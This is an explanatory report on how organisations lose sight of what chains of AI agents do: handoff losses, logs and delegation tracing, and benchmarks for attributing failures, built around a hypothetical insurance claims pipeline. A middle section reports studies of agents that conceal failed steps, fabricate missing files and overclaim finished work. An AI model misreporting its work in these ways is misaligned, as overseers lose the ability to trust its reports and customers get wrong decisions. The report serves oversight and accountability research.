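# Operational blindness in organisations that delegate work to chains of AI agents

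## What a chain of AI agents is and what it means to lose sight of one

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step towards a goal, acts through a software tool such as a database query, observes the result, and repeats until it finishes the task or something stops it. Organisations increasingly give agents work that employees used to pass to one another. Sometimes several agents share one piece of work, passing tasks and results among themselves. The people responsible for that work then receive a finished product without having watched the process that produced it.

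*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, defines an agent by its loop, in which the system acts and uses the result to choose its next action. Under this definition, a program that sends one prompt to a language model and files the answer is not an agent, but a system that can run a search, find nothing and try a different search is. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, permissions and memory, turns its text into actions and feeds back the results. The harness also keeps the trace, a sequential record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results.

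A chain, or pipeline, is a group of AI agents that complete one piece of work together. A handoff is the message or file by which one agent passes work to another. In the simplest chains, the agents work in a fixed order. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) describes software pipelines in which one agent plans, the next writes the code and another tests it, and names the loss of transparency as a central engineering problem of this design. Other chains have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task as it goes and assigns the parts to sub-agents. The same agent can run as many separate instances, each with its own working context, so the number of agents in such a chain may change from one minute to the next.

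### How many organisations run agents

The most useful recent figures come from McKinsey, a consultancy that also sells advice on AI. Its report *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted from 4 May to 8 June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The shares for any single function are much lower. IT has the highest at 12 percent, followed by knowledge management at 11 percent and software engineering at 10 percent.

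These figures are self-reported, and McKinsey weighted them by each country's contribution to global GDP. They come largely from senior staff. About seven in ten of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs were executives or senior managers. Executives cannot report agents they have never heard of, so the figures are partly affected by the same blindness this report examines. They are also weak evidence about insurance, where the breakdown by function is based on 44 respondents.

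A bigger limitation is that the survey counts agents rather than chains, and an organisation can run dozens of agents that never exchange a message. The evidence on chains is thinner. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely designed agents to coordinate, and most had several unconnected agents. Programming was the main exception, because commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Since 31 percent of the large-company respondents in the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues reported scaling coding agents, a fair number of organisations probably run their first chains inside a bought coding tool, whether or not anyone there thinks of it as a chain. Agents can also become linked by accident. Two productivity agents that work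 for different employees may affect each other through a shared document or calendar, and nobody will have documented the link.

### A claims chain

Reid and colleagues give an in-house pipeline for insurance claims as an example of a system in which one organisation controls every agent. Suppose an insurer runs a pipeline like this that handles 2,000 claims a day, with five agents working on each claim.

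1. The intake agent opens a record from the customer's web form or email and sorts the claim by type.
2. The document extraction agent reads the attachments, such as repair invoices and medical reports, and pulls out names, dates and amounts.
3. The policy lookup agent finds the customer's policy and reports what it covers, up to what limit, and with what excess (the part of a loss that the customer bears).
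4. The assessment agent compares the loss with the cover and sets the sum payable.
5. The payment letter agent writes to the customer to explain what the insurer will pay and why.

Every claim passes through four handoffs, so a day's work involves 10,000 agent runs and 8,000 handoffs, or more if any claims need a second pass. A human claims manager is responsible for all of it. Her dashboard shows the number of claims closed, the average time per claim and the total paid, and she can open any letter.

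This arrangement is more ambitious than what most organisations had in mid-2026. In the staged customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues came across, a router agent often directed each query to a specialist agent, with only one agent active at a time. The specialist received the whole original request, which left little room for misunderstanding. In the claims chain, however, the letter agent works from what the assessment agent passed on and may never see the repair invoice.

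### What operational blindness means

As a working definition, operational blindness is the state of an organisation that receives a chain's outputs but cannot reliably say what the chain did or whether it did it correctly. The phrase has no settled technical meaning, and people use related terms loosely. In *AI's operational blind spots*, a podcast episode from the trade publication ITPro, Hellard discusses the topic with an executive of the data-protection company Veeam. The highlights range from agents that attack a company's data to one that, by the guest's account, made an online retailer lose all its backups within nine seconds.

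*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a narrower and more useful idea, the monitoring blind spot, which is a type of failure that nobody has set up an alert for. Its example combines several enterprise deployments. A language model system began to produce longer responses, which were still valid but took up storage and made users wait. No alert covered response length, and the team noticed only three weeks later, while going through a backlog of support tickets. An insurer could have such a blind spot, but even with an alert for every failure it can think of, it could still be unable to explain why a particular customer received a particular sum.

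The definition concerns knowledge and leaves out the power to act. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, argues that human oversight takes more than a person nominally in the loop. The responsible person needs the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalation and remedy. The claims manager may have a stop button and the authority to press it, but if she is operationally blind, she can't tell when she should.

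### Three things the insurer may not know

The insurer may not know which agents are running, what they did, or whether it was right. These are separate problems, and solving one does little to solve the others.

An organisation may not even know which of its agents are running. Sharma (2026), in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, an opinion piece by a managing partner at the consultancy EY, claims that most enterprises can count the human users with access to their financial systems but few can count the AI agents. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but the claims chain shows how it could come about. The insurer's diagram has five boxes, but if the extraction agent is allowed to start sub-agents when a medical file is very long, dozens of agents may be at work on a busy day. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which a supervising agent shuts down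 while the sub-agents it started keep running, with nobody in charge of them. An old version of the assessment agent may also still be handling claims from one broker's website because no one retired it.

An organisation can also count agents that never run. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a production agent system, describes a daily analysis job that had been tested, registered and deployed. It never ran, because the last step, adding a line to the scheduler, depended on a person remembering it. One checking tool looked for only one of two relevant warnings, another reported success after the scheduler had rejected an installation, and a job that does not run writes no log. Failures of this kind, where an operational step never happened or the diagnostic tool was itself faulty, were the largest class in the study, with eight incidents, and included the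 ones that went unnoticed longest. The study covers only one system, so the proportions may not carry over, but staff who look for trouble by reading logs will surely miss an agent that leaves none.

Even if the insurer has an accurate list of its agents, it may not know what they did. A customer sends in a repair invoice for $1,900, receives $1,150, and asks why. The insurer's letter mentions a $500 excess and a $250 deduction for wear. To confirm that explanation, the claims manager has to find out which invoice the extraction agent read, which version of the policy the lookup agent retrieved, what the assessment agent received from both, and whether the reason in the letter is the one that produced the figure. Jenkins and colleagues write that a supervisor may see only the final output, although the events that mattered happened earlier, in a tool call, a retrieval step or a delegated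 subtask, and that another company may hold the logs. The claims manager lacks what they call traceability, the ability to reconstruct the circumstances in which a system acted, including the data, the model versions and the approvals.

Logs of some kind nearly always exist, but *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) argues that agent frameworks write them for debugging, not governance. They are meant to help a developer find out why a call failed, not to show a claims manager why the company paid out. The paper gives the example of a chain of four agents that take orders, manage stock, make the drinks and decide on refunds. An agent that restocks needlessly wastes money, and a customer can word a complaint so that the refund agent grants an undeserved refund. The paper claims that neither problem can be detected without access to the agents' reasoning.

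Even a perfect record of events does not show whether the work was right. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) gives the example of two kinds of monitoring tool. One can report that a call returned status code 200, a web server's signal for success, and the other that the model generated a response of 256 tokens (word fragments). Neither reading shows whether the agent's current behaviour is still reliable. In the claims chain, if one letter in a hundred states the wrong sum, twenty customers a day receive a wrong letter, and the dashboard looks the same as on a day with no errors. Complaints will reveal some of these errors, but mostly underpayments, since customers who receive too much have little reason to complain.

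Finding the rest requires someone to rework the claim from the original documents and compare the results. This is expensive, and automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong, makes people less likely to do it. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do best in software engineering because a program can test the output and errors surface quickly, whereas in law a qualified practitioner has to check it. A claims decision seems closer to law, because software can verify that the letter contains a policy number, but an assessor has to judge whether the wear deduction was fair.

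A correct result can be a problem too if nobody can explain how the agents reached it. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that a high-quality answer may be hard to use in accountable work if the steps behind it were opaque and fragile, and that a slightly worse answer with its evidence attached may be more valuable. For example, an insurer would probably prefer the answer with evidence when a customer disputes a payment.

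### Why this is not the black-box problem

People often call language models black boxes because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as a list of reasons. Operational blindness is a separate problem, not the same opacity repeated for each agent in a chain, and either can occur without the other.

Someone can know how every agent in a chain behaves and still not know what happened in a particular case. If the insurer replaced each of its five models with a printed rulebook that the claims manager knew by heart, she could say what the assessment agent would do with any input. But she still couldn't say what it did with a particular claim last Tuesday, because that depends on the input it received from the lookup agent, whose own input came from further up the chain.

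With rulebooks, she could find out what happened by running the claim through again, provided the insurer had kept the documents and a copy of the policy database as it stood on Tuesday. Even with those records, rerunning real agents may not show this. Jenkins and colleagues note that agents are non-deterministic and behave differently in a chain than when someone evaluates them alone. A second run that produces the same letter is therefore weak evidence about how the first run got there.

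The reverse is also possible. The insurer could manage its chain much as companies have always managed human staff, without any insight into how a language model works. If it kept a usable record of every handoff and had experienced assessors rework a random sample of claims each week, it would know what the chain did and roughly how often it was right.

So better explanations of individual models would leave much of the problem unsolved. Reid and colleagues point out that the planning and reasoning behind a decision are spread over several agents' contexts, so no single log holds the full chain of reasoning, even when each agent's own log is legible. They also note that agents that each pass their own safety tests can still fail as a system because of how they interact. Liu observes that by the time a result reaches a lawyer or an engineer, several agents may already have planned, retrieved,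 debated, revised and verified it, and that the person may be unable to see how this organisation of agents worked unless someone has instrumented the system.

More hopefully, Liu also points out that agents leave traces, which make recurring patterns of work unusually visible. People in a claims department settle a good deal in conversations that nobody writes down, so a chain of agents could in principle be easier to observe than the department it replaces. Whether it is depends largely on what the agents put into their handoffs.

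## What is lost when one agent hands work to another

An agent that receives a handoff often has nothing else to work from. It sees the earlier conversation, documents and failed attempts only if the sender or the harness passes them on. A chain can therefore lose information both as a person's request travels down to the agents that do the work and as their results travel back up.

### An instruction on its way down

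Reid and colleagues illustrate the downward direction with a travel booking. A contractor on a short-term job tells the company's general-purpose chatbot that he needs to fly to Sydney next week for the AustCyber conference and wants two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot can look up the conference dates and address, but a second agent makes the booking.

In the first version of the example, the chatbot sends the booking agent a plain-text request for flights to Sydney and two nights near the venue. The request repeats the contractor's message accurately, but it leaves out the departure airport and fare class because he never mentioned them. The booking agent assumes he is an executive leaving from head office, as the company's travellers usually are. Nothing in the request contradicts this, so the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

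In the second version, the chatbot has to fill in a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class, and it leaves two of them empty. The booking agent asks the chatbot to get the missing details from the contractor, and books only when it has them. Reid and colleagues call this a structured handoff. The message follows a schema, a fixed list of fields, and software can check that it is complete before the next agent starts.

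Neither agent in the free-text version made an obvious mistake. The chatbot passed on the information it had, and the booking agent's guess would have been right for most employees. But a manager who read both the handoff and the booking would find an accurate request and a valid ticket, with no sign that the booking agent had guessed.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a form of this problem in a product built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In that system, a lead agent divides a question among sub-agents, which search in parallel. At first the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The engineers concluded that every sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on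 tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

Other gaps arise because the sender assumes the receiver already has the information. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), written for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reports that agents wrongly assume they share state with the agents they start. People make the same mistake. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, writes in *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026) that he loaded coding guidance into his orchestrator and expected its sub-agents to follow it. He later found that a sub-agent receives such guidance only if the orchestrator passes it along.

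Few studies measure how often this happens. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, is one that does. In its system, an orchestrator briefs a coding sub-agent through two free-text fields, one for the task and one for the context, and every call starts a new conversation. In one build, the program had to read a contract from a field named file_data. The sub-agent never received that name and wrote code that looked for the contract under three other names, so the finished program never read the contract it had to review.

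In the benchmark, a handoff loss is a case in which the orchestrator had the field name but put it in none of its calls to the sub-agent. Cases in which the orchestrator never obtained the name, or the sub-agent received it and still got the code wrong, are counted separately. Handoff losses affected 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent) and were concentrated in compliance review, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44. The true share is probably higher, because a missing field name is easy to search for, while most lost context, such as a rule of the trade or an answer from a client, is hard to measure, according to the benchmark's discussion.

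Information can also reach the next agent but no longer direct what that agent does. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives an example in which the record still shows that an approval is missing, but the requirement to resolve this before sending is no longer treated as binding. Something similar could happen in the claims chain. The policy lookup agent finds that the insurer may pay only after an engineer has inspected the car, but hands over only "engineer's inspection: not on file". The assessment agent then has no reason to hold the payment, because it hasn't been told that payment depends on the inspection.

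### A result on its way back up

Much of the loss on the way up is deliberate. Anthropic describes search as a form of compression, in which each sub-agent reads a great deal and returns only what matters most to the lead agent. Its later guide, *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* (January 2026), gives rough figures for a customer-support system. Looking up an order produces more than 2,000 tokens of order history, and the sub-agent passes on only the 50 to 100 that the main agent needs. At least 95 percent of the text is dropped, and most of it is surely irrelevant. In the guide's sample code, the sub-agent returns the order's status and purchase date. If the customer's problem comes from a part bought in an earlier order, the main agent won't receive that information.

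The harness removes some information before any agent can decide what to keep. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) follows a diagnostic run through a system with several workers. The harness trims each tool's output to fit a budget, limits how many turns a worker gets, and drops older turns from the worker's history. Even a finding that the worker computed correctly is lost if the worker doesn't pass it to whatever writes the final verdict. The harness's cuts are systematic because they depend on the cutting rule and how the data is arranged. A harness that kept only the beginning of each document would lose the last page of every long medical report, which may well contain the doctor's conclusion, and the extraction agent couldn't warn anyone because it would never have read that page.

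Repeated summaries create a further problem, because an agent has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studies chains in which each agent spends one "life" in a simulated world and leaves a note for its successor. In worlds whose rules take several lives to work out, a rule exists for most of the chain only as scattered observations that no single agent can interpret, and these observations drop out of the notes. This loss disappeared in worlds that an agent could learn within one life. Longer notes helped, but rewording the request for a note did not.

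Simulated worlds differ from office work, and the paper cautions that its successors each faced a new instance of the world. But a harness that repeatedly condenses its context when it fills up also writes each summary from the last one. Suppose the extraction agent is working through a 300-page medical file. On page 12 a doctor mentions an old knee injury, and an early summary leaves it out as irrelevant. On page 240 another doctor attributes the same knee's condition to the accident. By then the chain has no record of the old injury, which would make an assessor suspicious.

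The paper also found that completion rates understate the loss. Models that already seldom reached the goal scored lower on partial progress, but their success rate barely changed. An insurer that counts closed claims would also understate the loss, because the claim with the knee injury still counts as closed.

### Why designers accept the loss

A designer could avoid much of this by giving the whole job to one agent, or by passing the full history along with every task. The main argument against both options is that a model's responses can get worse as its context grows, even when the context window is far from full.

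While four sub-agents were restructuring part of a codebase, Garg had the orchestrator check on them, as it had suggested. The tool fetched a sub-agent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, instead of a short status report, and a second check did the same. All of that text stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later turn. Garg came to believe, from what he says is limited experience, that a sub-agent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context, and that failed approaches and intermediate reasoning should stay with the sub-agent. He had no token counts for individual calls, so his ranking of what used the most tokens in the session relied on the orchestrator's account of its own mistakes.

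Failed attempts disappear from the record partly by design, because they would distract an orchestrator. But a claims manager judging how far to trust a result would often want to see them.

Systems with several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, according to Anthropic's guide, partly because they duplicate context and summarise results for handoffs. This weakens the cost argument for delegation, although separate contexts spare the orchestrator from carrying every document through every turn and allow cheaper models to do some of the work. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. That figure comes from the vendor and concerns models that are now old, and Anthropic attributes much of the benefit of such systems to using more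 tokens.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the trade-off with a simple mathematical model. A single agent's context grows with every step, and its chance of failing at each step depends on the length of that context. A chain resets the context at every handoff but incurs a "handoff tax". The paper defines this tax by comparing the negative logarithm of an agent's probability of completing its part when it starts from a summary with the same quantity when it starts from the full upstream record. It then corrects for the summary's shorter context, so that the tax covers only the damage done by missing information.

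If context length made no difference, the tax would be the difference between the two logarithms. If an agent succeeds 95 percent of the time with the full record and 90 percent of the time with a summary, the tax is ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.054. Four such handoffs multiply the chain's chance of success by (0.90/0.95)⁴, or about 0.81. Splitting the work raises the chance of success only if the shorter contexts prevent more failures than the handoffs cause. The model does not estimate the size of the tax in practice, and it assumes without proof that the tax is positive.

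In some jobs a fresh context is an advantage. Yan reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each code change that Devin writes, about 58 percent of them severe. He also reports that it works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. These are the company's figures for its own product, but the explanation is reasonable, since a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions can question them.

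Anthropic's guide bases the decision to split work between agents on how much background the receiving agent needs. Splitting works well for independent research questions but badly for successive phases of the same work, because each handoff loses context. By that standard, the claims chain is divided in the wrong places. Extraction, policy lookup and assessment are phases of one decision, and the assessment agent needs much of what the other two saw.

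### Reports that do not match the work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. This is worse than a short summary, which can still be true. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested directly for misleading reports in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* and call the behaviour "agentic upward deception", after the research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors.

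The researchers gave 11 language models 200 tasks from fields such as medicine, economics and law. Each task asked the agent to read a file, or to download one and then use it, but the researchers had set up the tasks so that the agent couldn't complete them as instructed. An honest agent would have reported the problem, and the instructions did not encourage it to lie. GPT-5, one of the models tested, judged whether the final response mentioned the failure or disclosed where the answer really came from.

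| What the agent faced | What counted as misreporting | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken file-reading tool | No mention of the failure | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| A file without the needed information | No mention of the gap | 55% (Llama-3.1-405B) | 90% (Kimi-k2) |
| An unreadable file next to a readable decoy | An answer from the decoy, with no mention of the file error | 2.5% (Llama-3.1-405B) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
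| No download tool | No mention of the failed download | 30% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) | 97.5% (Llama-3.1-405B and Deepseek-v3.1-terminus) |
| A file that does not exist online | No mention of the failed download | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (Deepseek-v3.1-terminus) |

The average across the models was 62.5 percent with the broken reading tool and 72 percent with the missing download tool. Some agents also wrote the missing file themselves, saved it under the requested name, and treated it as the downloaded original. Deepseek-v3.1-terminus did this in 70 percent of the cases where the file didn't exist. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the file was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but labelled them.

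These rates don't show how often agents misreport ordinary work, because every task contained a failure. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. More recent evidence suggests that newer models still misreport their work, but it provides no comparable rates. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the developers now look for the behaviour themselves. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding, and Anthropic acknowledges in its own documentation that Claude Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them.

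Anthropic's admission is especially relevant to chains. Guo and colleagues studied single agents that reported to a person. In a chain, the orchestrator may repeat a sub-agent's false claim without detecting the error, and the person then receives the claim from an agent whose own trace contains no failed step.

Less dramatic cases come from coding. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted false claims in agents' reports by type. The largest group was overstated success, with 235 claims (69.3 percent), and in 110 of these the agent reported incomplete work as finished. In one case, an agent had to ensure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all got the same indexes. Two relevant tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but under one condition its code exited before the step that ensured the indexes.

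### Omission, honest error and concealment

Suppose the extraction agent in the claims chain can't open a repair invoice. If it takes the amount, $1,900, from the customer's email and passes it on without naming the source, that is an omission. If it opens a different invoice, believing it to be the right one, and reports that amount, it has made an honest error. If it leaves out the problem or claims to have read the invoice in order to make the next agent believe nothing went wrong, it is concealing the failure.

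The assessment agent gets the same number in all three cases, so it can't tell them apart from the handoff alone. Comparing the report with the trace shows that they don't match, which is enough to meet the definition of upward deception used by Guo and colleagues. That definition requires only that the final report would count as a success and the actual sequence of actions would count as a failure, so an honest error can meet it too.

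A trace can sometimes rule out honest error by showing that the agent had already seen the failure when it wrote its report. Guo and colleagues present ten selected cases in which the agents had contrary evidence in their context, with log entries such as "Dose found: None" followed by a confident answer. The database case looks different because the passed tests gave the agent some grounds for its claim, though it seems to have inferred too much from them.

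It is harder to establish whether an agent left something out in order to mislead. When Guo and colleagues explicitly instructed agents to avoid guessing and to report anomalies, misreporting fell from 63.8 to 25 percent for Deepseek-v3.1-terminus, from 83.3 to 50 percent for Kimi-k2 and from 77.5 to 30 percent for GLM-4.5. A few added sentences probably wouldn't have had such a large effect if the models had a settled aim of hiding failures. The result fits better with their explanation that training favours answers that look complete and that agents treat error messages as minor glitches. The remaining cases are harder to describe as mere omission, since those agents had been told to report anomalies, but the evidence doesn't settle why they misreported.

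The claims manager can check the amount against the original invoice, which would catch the mistake whatever its cause. Asking for fuller reports should reduce omissions, but if an agent has mistaken one invoice for another, its fuller report will still contain the error.

### What a form catches

Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most effective technical measures, and they quote GitHub engineers who blame unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability". A form reliably catches an empty field or a date in the wrong format, and a required field could also have caught the lost field name in *AppSci-Bench*. Forms also give every handoff the same layout, so an organisation can check and log handoffs automatically.

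But the travel form worked only because the chatbot left two fields empty. Suppose it had entered the head-office airport and business class, reasoning as the booking agent did in the free-text version. The software would have accepted the form because every field was complete and valid, and the contractor would have received the same wrong ticket. The chatbot would have made the guess instead of the booking agent, with nothing in the form to mark it as a guess.

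Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that forms can encourage agents to leave failures unreported. Many of their file-reading tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list. When they removed this requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for Deepseek-v3.1-terminus, from 95 to 72.5 percent for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5 to 52.5 percent for GLM-4.5. If a format has no room for "I couldn't open the file", an agent must either break the format or give an answer it can't support. The experiment tested final answers to a person, so applying the result to handoffs between agents is an inference, but an insurer would be unwise to assume that handoffs are different.

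A better form would accept "unknown" in every field and record the source of each important value. The assessment agent learns more from "$1,900, repair invoice, page 1" than from "$1,900", and software can check whether that amount appears on that page. Reid and colleagues recommend a related measure for shared files: marking what an agent generated and what someone has verified. These measures don't guarantee that an entry is true, because an agent that reads the wrong invoice will also cite it, and the amount will pass the check.

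Forms also have room only for what their designer expected. If the extraction agent notices that the date on an invoice looks altered, there may be no field for it. A box for remarks would help, but it brings back the problems of free text. For some kinds of output, Anthropic suggests that sub-agents save their full work as files and pass the coordinator only a reference, so that no agent has to retell the contents. The assessment agent could then open the invoice itself, though this would lengthen its context. The claims manager could open it too, if the insurer keeps the files and she can tell which version the agents used.

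## Why full logs may not show what happened

Suppose the insurer keeps every file and a record of every handoff, and the customer with the $1,900 invoice still disputes the $1,150 payment. The claims manager can open a complete trace of the claim, but she still has to work out from a list of events why the insurer paid that amount, and then who is accountable for it.

### What a trace contains

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe unusually complete traces of three agent systems. They intercepted every request to a language model and every response. Each trace starts with the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. It then gives, for every step, the agent's name, complete input and text output, and the arguments, output and status of any tool call.

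Some logs keep only the outputs. With such a log, the manager in the claims chain could see that the assessment agent set the payment at $1,150, but would need the agent's input to see whether it had received the right policy. Chen and colleagues examined an older collection of 184 failed runs with only outputs, and concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the failures.

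Even a full trace may not show who authorised an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which user request authorised the recipient or which company policy allowed it. The fault may also lie outside the agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming an agent. If the policy database returned an outdated policy that day, all five agents may have done their work correctly.

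### How attribution fails

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation may fail to establish what caused an outcome. The record may be incomplete, for example because the harness never logged the sub-agent that read the medical file. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to find among hundreds of ordinary ones. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They call this last case diffuse causation, and say an investigator can then attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group.

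In their view, better record-keeping solves the problems of incomplete records and hidden steps. This is convincing for incomplete records but less so for hidden steps, because language models given complete traces still missed most of the decisive steps in the experiments described below.

An organisation may also know which agent was at fault but not which person or department is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues trace this to agents that share a service account, agents that serve several people without logging whose task they are doing, and identity systems that don't link an agent to an owner. They consider these control gaps that existing standards can close.

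### Who permitted what, and what the agents did

Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary logs record actions correctly but can't show which actions belonged to which delegation. A delegation, their basic unit, is a lasting permission that a person or service gives to an agent. Mishra and Sharad both work at Splunk, a log-analysis company owned by Cisco.

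For example, the claims manager asks the chain to settle a claim. At the same time, a fraud analyst asks the chain's extraction agent to check the same claim. Within a minute, five new events appear in the log. Events that the software recorded as one connected sequence share a trace number.

| Event | Trace number | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The extraction agent opens the claim file | T1 | D1: settle the claim |
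| 2. It starts a sub-agent for the medical report | T1 | D1: settle the claim |
| 3. The sub-agent reads the medical report | T2 | D1a: created under D1 |
| 4. The extraction agent reads the customer's past claims | T3 | D2: check for fraud |
| 5. It sends a summary to an outside investigator | T4 | D2: check for fraud |

The execution graph represents what the agents did. Each point is an event, and an arrow runs from each event to any event it caused. This log records only the arrow from event 1 to event 2. Event 2 caused event 3, but that arrow is missing because the sub-agent ran in a separate program that started its own trace.

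The authority graph shows who permitted what. Each point is a delegation, and an arrow runs from it to any delegation created under it. Here an arrow runs from D1 to D1a, and D2 has no arrows. The last column of the table lists the delegation each event belongs to, which connects the two graphs.

Ordinary logs lack that column. If the customer complains that the insurer sent medical details to an outsider, the manager can't be sure whether event 5 belonged to her request or the analyst's. The trace numbers suggest four separate jobs, the timing suggests one, and the claim number doesn't help because it is the same for every event.

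Mishra and Sharad prove that this ambiguity is general. In any log with at least two events and two delegations, the events can be divided between the delegations in more than one way. No field in the log depends on the division, so the log is identical in each case, and nobody can tell from it which division is the true one. Five events, for example, can be divided between two delegations in 2⁵ − 2 = 30 ways if each delegation gets at least one. (The paper's six-event illustration is faulty because its two supposedly different divisions are the same, but the proof doesn't rely on it.) The result is modest because it assumes that nothing in the log reveals the delegation, and an experienced investigator could often make a good guess from what the agents read and wrote.

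They propose a gateway, a piece of software between the agents and their tools. It stamps every tool call with a delegation number tied to an authenticated person or service, and links each sub-agent's delegation to its parent. It also translates each tool's operations into a few common verbs, such as "read" and "share", and marks any event whose delegation is unknown. The manager could then retrieve everything that happened under D1, including the sub-agent's work.

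She could also see an agent's activity spread beyond its task. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales data, then the customer database, then a table of employees' pay, and finally posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. These actions look unrelated in separate logs, but she could see the pattern if they were recorded under a single delegation number.

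The evaluation is mostly a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Grouping events by trace number recovered a median of 6 percent of a delegation's events when a job involved parallel reads across several tools, and 4 percent when agents often retried failed steps. Grouping events by time recovered a median of 100 percent in both cases, but left 169 possible groupings in the first and 130 in the second. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which method produced some of the other figures.

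The simulation took its correct answers from the gateway's own records, so the gateway's perfect score on the events it covered is not evidence of accuracy. The performance measurements are more informative, although they come from a small test deployment. The gateway added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95 percent of calls, and an investigator's query needed 1 to 3 operations instead of 6 to 14. If each agent run in the claims chain involved 20 tool calls, the extra data would be about 50 megabytes a day.

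An insurer could easily afford that. But the gateway records only the calls that pass through it, and its records don't show whether an action was intended or correct. The manager could use them to trace the $1,150 payment to her own request, but she probably knew that already. She has to examine the steps to find out whether the sum is wrong, and why.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

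*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for automating this search. It is the collection of 184 output-only logs from 127 multi-agent systems that Chen and colleagues later criticised.

The benchmark's central concept is the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would turn a failed run into a successful one. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from replacing agent i's mistake at step t with a correct action and letting the later steps adjust. The mistake was decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0. If a run contains several decisive errors, the benchmark counts the earliest.

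Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The researchers then had language models read the logs all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step where the mistake occurred.

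The best results of 2026 are higher, but they come from different collections of runs. Chen and colleagues gave the models complete traces, and in one experiment also let them rerun the system from a suspect step. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,140 long failures labelled by people, with an average of 156 steps, and presents a method that compares suspect steps with the handoff instructions before them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) re-examines three existing benchmarks, one of which contains 55 test failures that agents produced without anyone planting an error.

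| Test | Failed runs | Correct agent or role | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, best results | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, all runs | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, subset with GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 64.5% | 30.0% |
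| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, subset with Kimi K3 | 200 | 61.5% | 31.5% |
| Xu and Gao, unplanted failures (GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 55 | not reported | 54.5% |

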